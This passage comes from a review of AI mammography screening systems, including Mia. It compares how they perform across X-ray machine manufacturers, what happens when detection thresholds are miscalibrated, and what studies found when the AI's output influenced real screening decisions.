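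| Machine | Flagged at 23 (%) | Own threshold | Flagged at own threshold (%) | Cancers found at own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens Mammomat Inspiration | 23.5 | 37 | 12.9 | 65 of 74 |
| Philips MicroDose L50 | 5.0 | 16 | 8.4 | 27 of 35 |
| GE Senographe Pristina | 22.7 | 30 | 17.2 | 19 of 21 |

At the common threshold, the system found only 23 of the 35 cancers on the Philips images. Differences between the groups of women are unlikely to explain the low scores. After Blum and colleagues adjusted for age, breast density, screening history and other factors, the average score on Philips images was still about 10 points lower than on the others. An executive at the company that makes the system said most of its training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

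Separate thresholds reduced the total share of flagged cases from 18.6% to 12.7%. But the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same women, so the improvement would probably be smaller for other women.

Blum and colleagues conclude that the system remained poor on the Philips machine, and that some programmes may have to stop using AI on certain devices. The study gives clear evidence that the threshold failed on the Philips machine, but only weak evidence that the system ranked cases poorly there. The system found 27 of 35 cancers on Philips and 65 of 74 on Siemens, and with so few cancers the difference could easily be chance. Normal double reading found 33 of the 35, but that comparison favours the human readers, because most cancers entered the data only after a reader had noticed something.

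Each site used one machine at a time, so differences between sites could explain apparent differences between machines. One site changed its machine during the study. Comparing its images from before and after the change would keep the site the same, but the comparison would include few cancers.

### Four manufacturers and no large loss

Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023) reached a much more reassuring conclusion about Mia, the system used in Grampian, in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*. They studied 275,900 mammograms taken between 2009 and 2019 at three centres in the UK and one in Hungary, each using a different manufacturer's machines. Several of the researchers worked for Mia's developer, though an outside organisation carried out the main statistical analysis.

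In a simulated service, Mia replaced the second reader. If Mia's opinion matched the first reader's, that opinion was final. If not, the simulation used the original arbitration decision, or the original second reader's opinion if there had been no arbitration.

For every manufacturer, this arrangement was at least non-inferior to two human readers on recall rate, cancer detection, sensitivity and specificity, meaning that each result was less than 10% worse in relative terms. This margin allows a drop of up to 8.7 percentage points from the 87.1% sensitivity at the centre with Hologic machines. The actual drop was 2.3 points there and between 1.3 and 2.2 at the other centres. Sharma and colleagues expect the true loss to be smaller, because old records can't confirm a cancer that only Mia would have detected.

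These results look so different from Grampian's partly because human readers overrule the system's false alarms. Suppose Mia flags a healthy woman whom both original readers cleared. Mia and the first reader disagree, so the simulation uses the second reader's opinion, and the woman isn't recalled. Even if Mia had flagged every woman, the simulation would have recalled only those whom the first reader or the original process had recalled. A bad threshold would therefore mainly create extra work, and arbitration did rise, from 3.3% of cases to 12.3%. A camera system that acts without a human reader lacks this protection.

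Arbitration can't be the whole explanation, because Mia's own decisions were also consistent across the British centres. Its threshold carried over between the Hologic, GE and Siemens machines there, and it cleared between 89.2% and 89.9% of healthy women with each.

But a manufacturer's name doesn't identify a machine's model or software version. Each centre's figure is also an average over up to ten years, so it can hide a jump after a single upgrade. Nobody had evaluated Mia before on the model of machine that Grampian used. Kelly and colleagues found the same pattern with Google's system, which performed much the same across three manufacturers but recalled far more women on one Hologic model than on another. Both findings can be true, because a system can work well on average for every manufacturer and still fail on a particular model or software version.

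The simulation also can't separate the effect of the machine from the effect of the location. Mia cleared 96.1% of healthy women in Hungary, well above the British figures. Sharma and colleagues attributed this to regional differences, but the Hungarian centre was also the only one with IMS Giotto machines, so the equipment could be responsible.

### When the alarms lead to decisions

In most of these studies, the system's output had no effect on patients. De Vries and colleagues let the Mia system influence real decisions in Grampian in 2023. As usual, two people read the mammograms of each of the 10,889 women. If they cleared a woman whom Mia had flagged for recall, readers looked at her images again with Mia's marks on them.

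This happened in 1,345 cases. The readers recalled 55 of these women and found 11 cancers, on top of the 106 that normal reading had found. The extra work was modest, as 63% of the reviews took 30 seconds or less.

Mia's threshold was probably not ideal. The developer had recommended a new calibration, but the service's approval rules left no time for it, so the researchers used thresholds from the earlier data. Mia flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier work. De Vries and colleagues suggest that this could be natural variation or the result of another software change before the study began. Because people checked each alarm, a slightly low threshold took some extra time but did little harm. The study doesn't show how an upgrade during use would affect Mia, because the service had postponed all upgrades.

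*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) is a much larger study of real decisions, covering 463,094 women at 12 sites in Germany. Radiologists who used AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women. The radiologists chose when to use the system, so the two groups of women may have differed. The result is still good evidence that such a system can be useful in everyday screening, even if a change of machine affects its scores.

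All these figures exclude images that the systems never read. In Grampian, a computer fault kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching Mia, and Mia rejected another 1,260 examinations because they fell outside its intended use. In Switzerland, the system couldn't process images from one site's machine until September 2023, so Blum and colleagues excluded all 4,256 examinations from that site. Whether women screened there could have an AI reading depended on the type of machine, but the comparison of the three machines doesn't include that site.
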